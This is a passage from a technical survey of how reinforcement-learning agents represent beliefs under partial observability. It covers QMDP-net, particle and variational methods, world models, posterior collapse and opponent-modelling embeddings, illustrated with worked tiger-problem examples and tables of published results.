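*QMDP-Net* (Karkus, Hsu and Lee, 2017) describes a network for a robot that has a map of a building but does not know where on the map it is. The network stores its belief as an image, with one number for each square of the map. A filter module applies the belief filter to this image using ordinary neural-network layers, so training can adjust the transition and observation probabilities in those layers.

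A planner module then calculates Q-values for every square as if the robot could see its position, and averages them using the belief as weights:

q(a) = Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

This approximation, called QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action, so it places no value on gathering information. In the version of the tiger problem that ends when the agent opens a door, suppose the discount factor is 0.75 and the agent can also "wait", which gives no reward and no information. An agent that could see the tiger would earn 10 at the next step, so QMDP values waiting at 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 and listening at −1 + 7.5 = 6.5. An agent that follows QMDP therefore waits forever.

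Karkus and colleagues trained QMDP-net to imitate successful runs by a QMDP planner that had the true model. The network received the planner's actions and observations, but no beliefs after the initial one. The table gives the percentage of successful runs. Except in the last row, the networks were tested on maps or objects that did not appear in training.

| Task | QMDP planner with true model | QMDP-net | LSTM instead of the filter | Convolutional network with LSTM |
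|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 grid | 99.8 | 99.6 | 84.4 | 90.0 |
| 30 × 30 grid | 97.6 | 98.6 | 22.2 | 19.4 |
| 29 × 29 maze | 63.2 | 98.0 | 9.8 | 9.2 |
| Hallway2, a hard benchmark maze | 37.3 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 77.8 |
| Grasping by touch | 98.3 | 99.6 | 91.4 | 92.8 |
| One fixed grid | 98.8 | 98.6 | 97.0 | 98.4 |

The network in the fourth column keeps the planner but drops the filter, so comparing it with the full network shows the filter's contribution. The filter accounted for most of the difference on large unfamiliar grids but little or none on Hallway2 and the fixed grid, since a network that always faces the same building can learn good routes directly.

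QMDP-net often beat the planner it learned to imitate because training can distort its model in ways that compensate for QMDP's failure to account for the value of gathering information. Karkus and colleagues reproduced the effect by hand in the 29 × 29 maze. When they made the penalty for staying put 50 times as large and the penalty for turning right 10 times as large, the ordinary planner's success rate rose from 63.2% to 93.0%. The network's advantage also depended on the demonstrations, and it disappeared when they included the planner's failures.

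This distortion limits what a reader can learn from the network. In an example run on an 18 × 18 grid, the belief image broadly followed the exact belief. The planner was harder to read because the transitions it had learned for a given action did not match what that action did to the robot. The architecture thus improved performance and made the belief legible, but it did not make the model behind the decisions legible.

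In *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, Tan and Xu (2026) reduce QMDP's bias by searching several steps ahead through possible future beliefs before applying the approximation. They prove that the bias shrinks geometrically with search depth. In the tiger example, a deep enough search shows that waiting does not reduce the agent's uncertainty. But sampling error grows with depth, so for a fixed number of simulations, their bound on lost reward first falls and then rises as depth increases. The bound has separate terms for errors in the learned model, the particles, the simulations and the QMDP approximation, so a designer can see which part to improve.

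### Learning the states as well

QMDP-net needs a designer who knows what the underlying states are. *Deep Variational Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Igl, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2018) dropped this requirement. Its agent, DVRL, learns its own model of the environment and uses a set of particles to represent its belief about the model's variables. Each particle has a hidden state h, a random variable z and a weight w.

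At every step the agent draws particles from the old set in proportion to their weights. An encoder, which takes account of the new observation, proposes a value of z for each one, and a recurrent network updates h. The new weight is:

w = p(z | h, a) × p(o | h, z, a) ÷ q(z | h, a, o)

The numerator is the probability that the learned model gives to z and the observation together. The denominator corrects for the encoder proposing some values of z more often than others. In the tiger problem, z could be the tiger's position. After one growl on the left, an encoder that proposed each side half the time would give weights of 0.5 × 0.85 ÷ 0.5 = 0.85 on the left and 0.15 on the right. An encoder that had learned to propose the left 85% of the time would give every particle a weight of 0.5. The weights average 0.5, the probability of hearing that growl, in both cases, but the second encoder puts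 fewer particles on the less likely side.

Training increases both the agent's reward and the logarithm of the average particle weight. A second recurrent network processes the particles one at a time and compresses them into a vector for the actor and critic.

In the Mountain Hike task, the agent must stay on a ridge despite noisy position readings. DVRL scored higher than a recurrent agent, by an average of 11.4 points at the highest noise level. Of ten flickering Atari games, it did significantly better on five and slightly but significantly worse on one. On Pong, it scored 18.2 and the recurrent agent scored 6.3. On Chopper Command, scores fell when Igl and colleagues used a single particle, removed the term that trains the model, or stopped the reward signal from shaping the encoder.

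These tests support the claim that DVRL improves performance. Igl and colleagues improved their recurrent baseline before the comparison, although Ni and colleagues later showed how much such baselines depend on tuning. The evidence that DVRL's beliefs are legible is weaker. Igl and colleagues infer from the higher returns on Mountain Hike that DVRL estimated its position better. The agent learns its own variables for the particles, so a person cannot read a position from them directly.

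### Training the memory to predict

In the tiger problem, let b be the believed probability that the tiger is on the left. The next growl then comes from the left with probability 0.15 + 0.70b. After one growl on the left, b is 0.85 and this prediction is 0.745. The belief can be recovered from the prediction, since (0.745 − 0.15) ÷ 0.70 = 0.85, so a memory that can supply the prediction must contain the belief. Predictive state representations use the same idea.

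Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, applied it to neural networks. The network's memory is a GRU that reads observations and actions. One version learns to predict the next image. Another uses contrastive predictive coding, in which a classifier learns to distinguish the observation that came some steps later from one chosen at random. A variant also gives the classifier the actions the agent took in between. The contrastive versions can capture a distribution over future observations, while the image predictor can represent only their mean.

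To check whether the memory held a belief, Guo and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict the agent's true position and orientation from it, without letting them influence what the memory learned. In a small gridworld, the predicted probabilities were first spread across many squares, then narrowed as the agent's movements ruled some out. When the agent saw the top wall at step 32, only three neighbouring squares remained. The predictions settled on the right one about 20 steps later.

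They then tested the memories in three-dimensional environments. The table gives the classifiers' average loss on position and orientation, where lower is better. The contrastive columns are for the variant that includes actions.

| Environment | Next image | Contrastive, 1 step ahead | Contrastive, up to 30 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room with fixed objects | 0.118 | 0.689 | 0.240 |
| Nearly symmetrical room | 0.517 | 2.274 | 0.689 |
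| Maze | 0.178 | 0.638 | 0.182 |
| Natural terrain | 1.831 | 3.348 | 1.589 |

Predicting far ahead made the contrastive memory much better everywhere, and it gave the best results on the terrain, where the images were most complex.

A network with a good memory can still have a high loss. Solinas, Haluška and colleagues (2025) prove in *Neural Bayesian Filtering* that the average loss of a predicted distribution has three parts: the uncertainty in the true belief, the information that the summary has lost, and the error in turning the summary into probabilities. After two growls in the tiger problem, a perfect filter has an average loss of 0.278. A memory that kept only the latest growl would have an average loss of at least 0.423, even with a perfect classifier, and the extra 0.145 is due to the lost information. That classifier's probabilities would be well calibrated, meaning that events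 it gave a probability of 0.85 would happen 85% of the time, but they would not be the true belief, which depends on both growls.

Guo and colleagues had no exact posterior for their three-dimensional environments, so they could not separate these parts. They attribute much of the loss in the nearly symmetrical room to real ambiguity, because the classifier's predictions showed mirror-image positions. In another test, they placed the agent in one of two identical hallways, and the predictions covered both until the agent could see out of the exit.

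The memories recorded little about objects that did not affect later observations. The contrastive memory's loss on object positions was 0.164 when objects had no effect and 0.086 when touching one teleported the agent back to its starting point. A predictive memory keeps information that helps prediction, which may not be the information an agent needs to make decisions. The agent acted at random in these experiments, so the results are evidence that the memories can be interpreted, but they do not show how well an agent would perform with them.

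### The evidence lower bound

The third approach trains an encoder to output a distribution q over the unseen variables. It would be ideal to compare q with the true posterior, but that is usually the very thing that nobody can compute. The evidence lower bound, or ELBO, gets around this. For an observation o and an unseen variable s:

log p(o) ≥ E_q[log p(o | s)] − KL(q(s | o) ‖ p(s))

The left-hand side, called the evidence, is the log-probability that the model gives to the observation. E_q means an average over values of s drawn from q. The first term on the right, the reconstruction term, is higher when q favours values of s that explain the observation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. The divergence term penalizes q for departing from the prior, p(s), which is the model's distribution over s before the observation.

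The table works this out for the tiger problem after one growl on the left.

| Probability q gives to the left | Reconstruction | Divergence | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.030 | 0 | −1.030 |
| 0.85 | −0.423 | 0.270 | −0.693 |
| 1.00 | −0.163 | 0.693 | −0.856 |

Certainty gives the best reconstruction but a large divergence from the prior. The ELBO is highest when q is 0.85, the Bayesian answer. There it equals log 0.5, the log-probability of the growl. The ELBO falls short of log p(o) by exactly the divergence between q and the model's posterior, so raising the ELBO trains the model to explain the data and the encoder to approximate that posterior. If the model's value for the agent's hearing accuracy were wrongly set to 95%, the best q would be 0.95. DVRL's average weight gives a version of this bound for sequences.

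### Hidden tasks and world models

VariBAD, a method that Zintgraf and colleagues published in 2020, applies the ELBO to an agent that does not know which of many related tasks it faces. The task might be to find a goal in an unknown place, or to play against an unfamiliar opponent. The unseen variable is a vector m that describes the task and stays the same throughout. If τ is a whole trajectory of observations and rewards, the ELBO becomes:

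E_q[log p(τ | m)] − KL(q(m | history so far) ‖ p(m))

A recurrent encoder reads the history and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over a latent variable m. A decoder uses m to predict the whole trajectory, including steps the encoder has not yet received, so m has to describe the task and not just the past. The policy receives the mean and variance, which lets it explore when the task is uncertain.

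In a small gridworld with an unknown goal, Zintgraf and colleagues used the decoder's reward predictions to map where the agent expected the goal to be. Squares dropped off the map as the agent searched them, and its search was close to optimal. In this case, the explicit belief helped the agent perform well and made it easier to interpret. However, the map came from the decoder because the mean and variance of m are not grid coordinates.

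The Dreamer agents of Hafner and colleagues apply the same bound at every time step. Their world model combines a recurrent hidden state hₜ with a random variable zₜ. The model predicts a distribution for zₜ from hₜ alone. When the observation arrives, an encoder uses it to produce a second distribution, and the divergence term keeps the two close. The agent trains on imagined sequences generated from the predictions alone. DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations.

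The distribution of zₜ can differ from the agent's belief, although the two are easily confused. In the tiger problem, zₜ could record which side the latest growl came from, while hₜ kept count of the growls from each side. The encoder would then put all its probability on one value of zₜ while the agent was still unsure where the tiger was. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap replaced the recurrent network with a transformer in Dreamer 4 (2025), which learned to reach diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Gupta, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the methods that summarise history implicitly. World models have performed well, and people can watch the futures they predict, but these futures are samples of what might be observed and do not give a probability for each underlying state.

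### Posterior collapse

The ELBO also has a solution in which the unseen variable carries no information. Suppose the decoder ignores s and assigns a probability of 0.5 to a growl on each side. After one growl, the reconstruction term is log 0.5, or −0.693. The encoder can leave q equal to the prior, so the divergence is zero and the ELBO is −0.693, the same as for the correct model with the exact belief. This solution, in which the approximate posterior matches the prior whatever the agent observes, is called posterior collapse.

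With more data the correct model may gain an advantage. Over two growls it averages −1.261, because it can predict that they will usually agree, while a decoder that treats them as independent coin tosses averages −1.386. But a decoder that receives the first growl as input when it predicts the second can learn that they agree 74.5% of the time, and so reach the same −1.261 without using s. A powerful decoder therefore makes collapse more likely, as does a recurrent hidden state that gives the decoder another source of information about the past.

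A collapsed model can still support good decisions if the policy receives the recurrent hidden state. But someone who read only the approximate posterior would see 0.5 at every step and conclude that the agent had learned nothing about the tiger. To prevent collapse, designers can restrict the decoder or phase in the divergence penalty. DreamerV3 stops penalizing divergence once it falls below a small threshold, which removes the incentive to push it to zero.

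### Beliefs with two peaks

Many encoders output a mean and a variance, which define a Gaussian with a single peak. Suppose an object is equally likely to be at −1 or +1. The Gaussian with the same mean and variance as this belief peaks at 0, where the object never is. Its density is 0.40 there, compared with 0.24 at each of the two possible positions, and 38% of its probability lies within half a unit of 0.

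Training with the ELBO can produce a different error. The divergence it minimizes heavily penalizes q for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, so if the two peaks are narrow, the best Gaussian covers just one. The encoder then assigns nearly all the probability to the left, for example, when the object is equally likely to be on the right.

A decoder can sometimes avoid this limit. If it treats negative values of an unseen variable as "left" and positive values as "right", a Gaussian centred on 0 gives each side equal probability, and its mean no longer represents a location. The belief is correct, but it can't be read without the decoder.

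Gupta and colleagues built a task called Hideout Ant Tag to show what an agent loses when it receives only a mean and covariance. A simulated four-legged robot hunts a target that is in one of two dens on opposite sides of the centre. The target is in the near den, 2.4 units from the centre, with probability 0.74, and in the far den, 6.75 units from the centre, with probability 0.26. The higher probability of the near den offsets its shorter distance, so the mean lies at the centre. In half the episodes the arrangement is reversed, which leaves the mean and covariance unchanged, and entering a den from the wrong arrangement ends the episode in failure.

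All the agents used the same particle filter and differed only in how they encoded the particles. The agent that encoded them as a mean and covariance succeeded in 29% of episodes. Agents with learned encoders that read the whole set of particles succeeded in 73% to 75%. Adding higher moments, which describe features such as asymmetry, to the mean and covariance was enough to raise the success rate to 72%.

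Separate summaries for each variable can also discard the connections between variables. Solinas, Haluška and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Embedding Tree Search*, give the example of two cells that may each contain an object. In one belief exactly one cell is occupied, and in the other either both are or neither is. Each cell has a 0.5 probability of being occupied under both beliefs, so the two beliefs have the same mean and variance for each cell. An action that is rewarded only when both cells are occupied is worthless under the first belief but valuable under the second.

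### A memory made of a mean and an uncertainty term

*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) proposes a memory made up of a mean and an uncertainty term. RWKV is a recurrent language-model architecture that trains in parallel and needs only a fixed amount of memory. Xiao's experiment used a small RWKV-style network, not a full RWKV model.

The agent has to guess a hidden label, which is −1 or +1. At each step it can either observe the label plus random noise or commit to a guess. Each observation reduces its reward by 0.05, a correct guess adds 1, and a wrong guess subtracts 1. The noise level varies between episodes, and the agent is not told it. Three observations that average 0.5 make +1 almost certain if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, but only 89% likely if it is 1.2. A good agent must therefore estimate how reliable its observations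 are.

Xiao compared three agents and trained each one three times. Training used noise levels from 0.3 to 1.2, and the last column gives results for levels from 1.2 to 1.8.

| Agent | Average return | Hard episodes | Very hard episodes | Noise above training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.909 ± 0.006 | 0.836 ± 0.017 | 0.809 ± 0.018 | 0.630 ± 0.008 |
| Recurrent summary | 0.924 ± 0.008 | 0.861 ± 0.016 | 0.820 ± 0.021 | 0.643 ± 0.011 |
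| Mean and uncertainty | 0.919 ± 0.013 | 0.862 ± 0.025 | 0.822 ± 0.030 | 0.650 ± 0.015 |

The experiment shows no clear performance gain for the belief-state agent. It was slightly ahead on the hardest episodes, but every gap between the two recurrent agents was smaller than the variation between runs. Calibration was also nearly the same. Above the training range, the average gap between an agent's confidence and its accuracy was 0.160 with the uncertainty term and 0.164 without it.

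Naming parts of the memory "mean" and "uncertainty" does not make it a Bayesian belief. Xiao trained the basic agent on reward alone, which does not require its numbers to match a posterior. For a label that must be −1 or +1, the exact posterior has two peaks, and its mean m fixes its variance at 1 − m². A separate uncertainty term can therefore add information only about the noise level, not the label. When Xiao added a training target taken from the true posterior, the return above the training range fell to 0.634 and the calibration gap rose to 0.170.

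*From Tokens to Latent States*, by Li, Sun and colleagues, uses the word "belief" even more loosely. Its system converts observations and actions into mixtures of word vectors, feeds these to a frozen language model, and treats the model's internal vectors as belief states. In randomly generated mazes, it received more reward than agents with an LSTM or no memory. The vectors may preserve useful information about the history, but the method never fits them to a posterior.

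### Learning to update a belief

Work on learned belief updates tries to base the representation more closely on Bayes' theorem. The Wasserstein Believer, which Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a simplified model of the environment and trains a network to imitate the belief filter in that model. It requires access to the true state, but only during training. The method guarantees that, if the losses are small enough, the learned beliefs preserve the information the agent needs to estimate future rewards. This guarantee links legibility to performance more directly than a high score does, although the beliefs are about the states of the learned model, which a person may still have to decode.

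Neural Bayesian Filtering (Solinas et al., 2025) stores the belief as a vector and trains a generator that turns the vector back into sample states. It computes the update from the environment's known rules instead of learning it. At each step the generator produces a set of particles, the transition function moves them, the observation function weights them, and an encoder compresses the result into a new vector. An ordinary particle filter that repeatedly copies its highest-weighted particles may end up with only a few distinct ones. Neural Bayesian Filtering generates fresh particles at each step, so this loss of variety does not build up. Because the rules stay outside the network, the filter can also handle new rules without retraining, provided they lead to the kinds of beliefs it was trained on. A person can inspect the belief at any time by drawing samples from it.

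Belief Embedding Tree Search uses these vectors to plan. Solinas and colleagues added a component that records how pairs of variables occur together, which addresses the two-cell problem. They compared the planner with four others on six versions of three benchmark tasks. It was the best or close to the best on all six, while each of the others did badly on at least one. On the two versions with the most complex beliefs, it did much better than the others even when it chose actions without searching. One of these was PocMan, a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. The learned vectors also predicted future reward in PocMan better than the means and standard deviations from a particle filter with 16 times as many particles. All these tasks have known rules, so the results do not show that an agent could learn such a belief from reward alone.

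### Accurate beliefs and poor decisions

An accurate belief can still be a poor input for a policy. In Faint Beacon, a task from Gupta and colleagues, an agent searches for the one of five survivors whose radio transmits least often. The agent receives particles that show where the signals come from, and the smallest cluster marks the right survivor. With a set transformer, the most flexible encoder in the study, the agent succeeded in 12% of episodes when the encoder learned from reward alone. Pretraining the encoder to reconstruct the particles gave a success rate of 13%, while pretraining it to predict the direction and distance of the right cluster gave 88%.

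Such training targets can also reduce performance. In Lantern Ant Tag, where the robot rarely sees its target, another encoder succeeded in 59% of episodes when trained on reward alone. When Gupta and colleagues first trained it to predict the target's position and then froze it, the success rate fell to 30%. They attribute losses of this kind to replacing a belief that should remain uncertain with a single estimate, which leaves the policy without information about how much searching remains.

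Gupta and colleagues argue that explicit beliefs help investigators, who can check whether a system failed because the belief was wrong or because the policy made a poor choice. In Faint Beacon, for example, the particles were accurate by design, so the failures must have come from the encoder or the policy. It would take further experiments to find out which of the two was at fault and what rule the policy was following.

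## How is a player turned into a vector?

A player embedding is a learned vector that represents a particular player or their way of playing. An agent needs one because other players affect what happens next, and it cannot see how they choose their actions. *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Moreno, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) explains that an agent can treat other players as part of its environment as long as their policies stay fixed, so the game becomes an ordinary POMDP. The underlying state then includes who the other players are, how they play and what they know.

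A poker example shows how these unknowns interact. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and equally likely to be a cautious player or a bluffer. Both types bet 90% of their strong hands, but the cautious player bets 10% of weak hands and the bluffer bets 60%. After the opponent bets, Bayes' theorem gives the probabilities in the last column of the table.

| Underlying state | Probability before the bet | Chance of betting | Probability after the bet |
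|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, strong hand | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Cautious, weak hand | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Bluffer, strong hand | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Bluffer, weak hand | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

The probability of a strong hand rises to 0.72. It would be 0.90 if the agent knew the opponent was cautious, and 0.60 if it knew the opponent was a bluffer. If the opponent then shows a weak hand, the probability that the opponent is a bluffer rises to 0.86. The next deal has new cards but the same opponent, so the agent can carry this information forward.

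This calculation needs a list of player types and each type's betting habits. An agent without such a list can instead learn a vector from examples of play.

### A Q-network with information about the opponent

If every opponent plays the same fixed policy, ordinary Q-learning needs no model of the opponent, because its estimates average over the opponent's actions in the right proportions. If opponents differ, the average may lead to a response that suits none of them. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) addressed this with a deep reinforcement opponent network (DRON). One part of the network processes the state, and another processes hand-picked statistics about the opponent's past behaviour. Unlike the similarly named DRQN, it has no recurrent layer.

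DRON comes in two versions. One joins the two sets of features and calculates Q-values from the result. The other is a mixture of experts, in which several small networks each estimate Q-values from the state, and the opponent's statistics determine how much weight each estimate gets:

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

The weights wᵢ are positive and add up to one.

He et al. tested DRON on a simple soccer game on a 6 × 9 grid, against an opponent that randomly chose to attack or defend in each game. The statistics included how often the opponent approached or avoided the agent. The table gives average rewards, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

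| Agent | Against attacker | Against defender |
|---|---|---|
| DQN trained only against the attacker | 0.897 | 0.480 |
| DQN trained only against the defender | −0.272 | 0.504 |
| DQN trained against both | 0.811 | 0.498 |
| DRON, joined features | 0.875 | 0.493 |
| DRON, mixture of experts | 0.870 | 0.486 |

An ordinary DQN trained against both opponents lost some reward against the attacker. DRON recovered most of that loss and did almost as well against the defender.

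The other test used records of people playing quiz bowl, a trivia game in which players can interrupt a question to answer it. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5. DRON received the opponent's error rate, how many questions they had answered and how early they usually interrupted. The mixture of experts averaged 1.29 points per question and the ordinary DQN 0.95. Against players who waited until the last quarter of the question, the DQN lost 1.01 points on average, while the mixture gained 0.56 and the version with joined features gained 0.81. DRON had time to wait for more clues against these players.

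The weights in the mixture resemble a belief about the opponent's type, but reading them as probabilities of each type would need a separate test to justify it. He and colleagues describe each expert as capturing one type of strategy, but training for reward does not require the experts to match the types. In soccer, the score was about the same with two, three or four experts, although the opponent had only two modes.

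### Learning to imitate players and tell them apart

DRON depends on a person to choose useful statistics. Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems*, trained an encoder to find them. The encoder converts each observation-action pair into a vector, then averages the vectors over an episode to produce the embedding.

Part of the training objective is imitation. A policy network receives the embedding from one episode and learns to predict the same player's actions in another. Memorising the details of a single episode doesn't help, so the embedding has to capture something that persists between episodes.

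The rest of the objective is identification, which compares three embeddings. Let r and p come from different episodes of the same player, and n from an episode of someone else. The loss is:

d = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(‖r − n‖ − ‖r − p‖))²

Here ‖r − n‖ is the distance between r and n. If the other player's embedding is 3 units from r and the same player's is 1 unit away, the loss is about 0.01. If the distances are equal, it is 0.25, and if they are swapped, it is about 0.78. Training therefore draws embeddings of the same player together and pushes those of different players apart. The full objective maximizes the log-probability of the imitated actions minus λ × d, where λ sets the weight given to identification.

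Grover and colleagues tried this on 25 simulated four-legged robots that wrestle each other. They divided the average distance between embeddings of the same robot by the average distance between embeddings of different robots, so a lower ratio means clearer separation. For robots not seen in training, the ratio was 0.21 with the full objective, 0.23 with imitation alone and 0.27 with identification alone. Training only to predict actions thus separated the robots better than training only to tell them apart. Separation was much weaker in a cooperative task in which one agent guides another with short messages. The ratios for new players were between 0.82 and 0.86, and identification alone gave the lowest.

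They then trained new wrestlers that received the opponent's embedding as an extra input. With or without embeddings, the wrestlers almost always beat the opponents they had trained against, but those with embeddings won more often against new opponents. Wrestlers performed worse when given the wrong opponent's embedding. Unlike a separation ratio, this result is evidence that the wrestler's policy used the embedding. An embedding of all zeros reduced performance even more, but that result is harder to interpret because the policy had never received such an input in training.

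### Inferring a player from the agent's own observations

Grover and colleagues' encoder reads the other player's observations and actions, but a poker player seldom sees an opponent's cards. In *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems*, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2020) used a version of the evidence lower bound to train an encoder that reads only the agent's own observations, actions and rewards. Their example is a 25-round prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent either always defects or plays tit-for-tat, copying the agent's previous move. The agent should defect against the first and cooperate with the second, so it has to work out which one it faces from the responses to its own moves.

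Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed a simpler method called local information agent modelling, or LIAM. A recurrent encoder reads the agent's own history and outputs an embedding z. During training, a decoder uses z to predict what the other player is observing and doing at that moment. The loss for each step is:

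(predicted observation − actual observation)² − log p(actual action | z)

After training, the agent no longer needs the decoder or the other player's data. Its policy receives z along with its own latest observation.

In one test environment, two agents must each reach the landmark of their own colour. Each agent can see the other's colour but not its own, so the information it needs is in the other agent's observation. The two can exchange messages. After ten steps, the decoder recovered the agent's own colour from z with over 90% accuracy. In one episode, the decoded values for the three colours were all near 0.3 at the start. By step 7, the decoder favoured blue and the agent was heading for the blue landmark. After more messages, the decoder switched to red, the correct colour, and the agent changed course.

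Papoudakis and colleagues note that the decoded values are not strictly probabilities, since some fall below 0 or above 1. However, the best prediction under a squared error is the average of the possible answers, so a well-trained decoder should give each of three equally likely colours a value of about one third. The embedding then carries something close to a belief, although LIAM outputs a single vector rather than a distribution. A variational version of LIAM earned less reward, which Papoudakis and colleagues attribute to the divergence penalty removing useful information.

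In all three environments, LIAM's rewards were closer to those of an agent that could see the other player's data during play than to those of a recurrent agent with no model of the other player. LIAM also beat a network that learned to classify which of ten fixed policies it faced. The classifier came close to LIAM in the colour task, where the policies sent clearly different messages, but it could not tell the policies apart in the other two environments.

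LIAM's embedding describes the current situation as well as the player. When Papoudakis and colleagues plotted embeddings from the colour task, each policy's embeddings formed several clusters, which they think may correspond to different colours and messages. They measured rewards in play with the ten policies used in training, so the results do not show how well LIAM works with new players. The method also fails if the other player's actions have no effect on what the agent observes.

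LIAM assumes that the other player's policy never changes. Davies, Tian and Wang (2020) dropped this assumption in *Learning to Model Opponent Learning (Student Abstract)*. They summarised each episode and fed the summaries to an LSTM, whose hidden state tracks how the opponent changes as it learns. In a game where a defender keeps an attacker from a goal, this model predicted the attacker's actions more accurately than a version that ignored the attacker's learning.

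### The Theory of Mind network

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, a network that predicts what other agents will do from their observed behaviour. It is named after theory of mind, psychologists' term for the human ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. ToMnet represents each agent with two embeddings. A character network processes each of the agent's past episodes and sums the results into a character embedding. A mental-state network processes the current episode so far and produces an embedding of the agent's current mental state. A prediction network uses both embeddings to predict the agent's next action, the object it will finally take and the places it will visit.

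The simplest experiment has an exact answer. Each agent chose among five actions at random with its own fixed probabilities, which Rabinowitz and colleagues drew from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. If an observer has seen N actions, of which n were "left", the Bayesian probability that the next action is "left" is:

(α + n) ÷ (5α + N)

When α is 0.01, most agents strongly prefer one action, so observing a single move to the left raises the probability that the next move is also to the left from 0.20 to 0.96. When α is 3, agents are much less predictable, and the same observation raises it only to 0.25. ToMnet's predictions closely matched the exact probabilities for the population it had trained on. The counts of the five actions are a sufficient statistic here, and the two-dimensional character embeddings were arranged by these counts.

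In a harder experiment, the agents were neural networks looking for objects in a maze. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. An unrestricted character embedding of eight numbers had no structure the researchers could recognise. They then made the embedding a Gaussian distribution and penalised its divergence from a fixed prior. Two of the eight dimensions then separated the kinds of agent, two represented the agent's favourite object, and the other four collapsed to the prior. The embeddings also split the agents without memory into two groups the researchers hadn't known about, one that explored clockwise and one that explored anticlockwise.

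Rabinowitz and colleagues also adapted the Sally-Anne test, in which a child has to say where someone will look for an object that was moved in their absence. An agent saw its favourite object, then went elsewhere to reach a subgoal, and sometimes the objects swapped places while out of its sight. ToMnet was given a view of the whole maze, but it correctly predicted that the agent would head back to where the object had been, even when ToMnet's training included no swaps. A network could make the same prediction without representing beliefs, by learning that agents respond only to changes near them. However, when the agents had different fields of view, ToMnet also had to infer from past behaviour how far each one could see.

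In a further experiment, ToMnet learned to predict the agents' beliefs about where the objects were. To get training data, the researchers added an output to each agent that estimated every object's location. The agent computed both these estimates and its actions from the same hidden state, but the estimates did not cause the actions. ToMnet therefore learned to predict what could be decoded from an agent, which may differ from the information the agent used to choose its actions.

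*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes several successors. ToMnet+ infers social relationships from how agents interact. Trait-ToM represents an agent's character with "fast weights" instead of a vector, and these change the prediction network's parameters.

### Beliefs about other players' beliefs

Another player's decision depends on what that player believes, which may include beliefs about the agent. Moreno and colleagues define a hierarchy of such beliefs. A zeroth-order belief is a distribution over the state of the environment. A first-order belief is a distribution over other players' zeroth-order beliefs, a second-order belief is a distribution over their first-order beliefs, and so on.

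A two-player version of the tiger problem shows what can go wrong. Each time the first player listens, they have a 50% chance of hearing a growl that reveals the tiger's door. The second player also hears any growl but can't tell which door it comes from, and must guess whether the first player will open a door or keep listening. The first player is certain where the tiger is after a growl, but still at even odds after silence.

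Suppose the second player's network learns from single samples of the first player's belief. After a growl, the sample is "left" half the time because the tiger is on the left half the time. After silence, it is also "left" half the time because the first player has no idea where the tiger is, so the network cannot distinguish a first player who knows from one who doesn't. If the network learns from ten samples at once, all ten agree after a growl, so the probability that they are all "left" is 0.5. After silence, that probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. In the experiment, agents that learned from groups of ten samples solved the game, while those that learned from single samples failed.

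Moreno and colleagues gave each agent a recurrent network that encodes its beliefs and a generative model that turns the encoding into nested groups of samples. To train the first-order belief, the agent runs its own network on the other player's history, draws samples of what that player would believe, and learns to predict those samples from its own history alone, so it needs the other player's history only during training. Computation grows roughly as (nK)ˡ for n players, K samples and beliefs of order l. With two players and ten samples, each further order multiplies the computation by about 20.

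The test game, Running with Scissors, is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which two players gather items in a small world before they confront each other. An agent does best if it works out what its opponent is collecting. Agents with zeroth-order or first-order beliefs earned more than recurrent agents without such beliefs. First-order agents also beat zeroth-order agents when they learned from ten samples at a time, but not from one.

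In this game, an agent's performance depended on what it learned to predict. An agent that predicted the opponent's actions and visual observations, much as LIAM does, performed poorly. The successful agents predicted a short, hand-written description of the state, namely how many of each item the players held. LIAM's own tests used short lists of numbers as observations, and Papoudakis and colleagues warn that with images, a decoder may mostly learn to reconstruct irrelevant pixels.

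### Embedding a thousand hockey players

In *Learning Agent Representations for Ice Hockey*, Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2020) studied professional players, some of whom hardly ever play, a problem that does not arise with simulated players. Their data cover 4,534,017 events and 1,003 players from the 2018–19 National Hockey League season. Each event records who has the puck, what that player does and the situation in the game.

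The variational recurrent ladder agent encoder (VaRLAE) predicts the player from the state s, the action a and the reward r, which records whether a goal follows. The state includes a recurrent summary of the game so far. Because the model predicts the player from all three, rather than predicting an action from the player, the embedding can reflect where a player tends to act and how successful the player is, as well as how the player chooses actions.

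VaRLAE computes a new embedding z for every event. Before it receives the player's identity, it has a prior, p(z | s, a, r), which describes the kind of player likely to be involved. For a shot from close to the net, the prior might favour values of z typical of forwards. Once the model receives the identity, the encoder produces an approximate posterior, q(z | s, a, r, player), which is the player's embedding in that situation. Training maximizes a form of the evidence lower bound:

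E_q[log p(player | z)] − β × KL(q(z | s, a, r, player) ‖ p(z | s, a, r))

The first term rewards embeddings from which a decoder can identify the player. The divergence term works as it did in the tiger example, except that the prior now changes with the situation.

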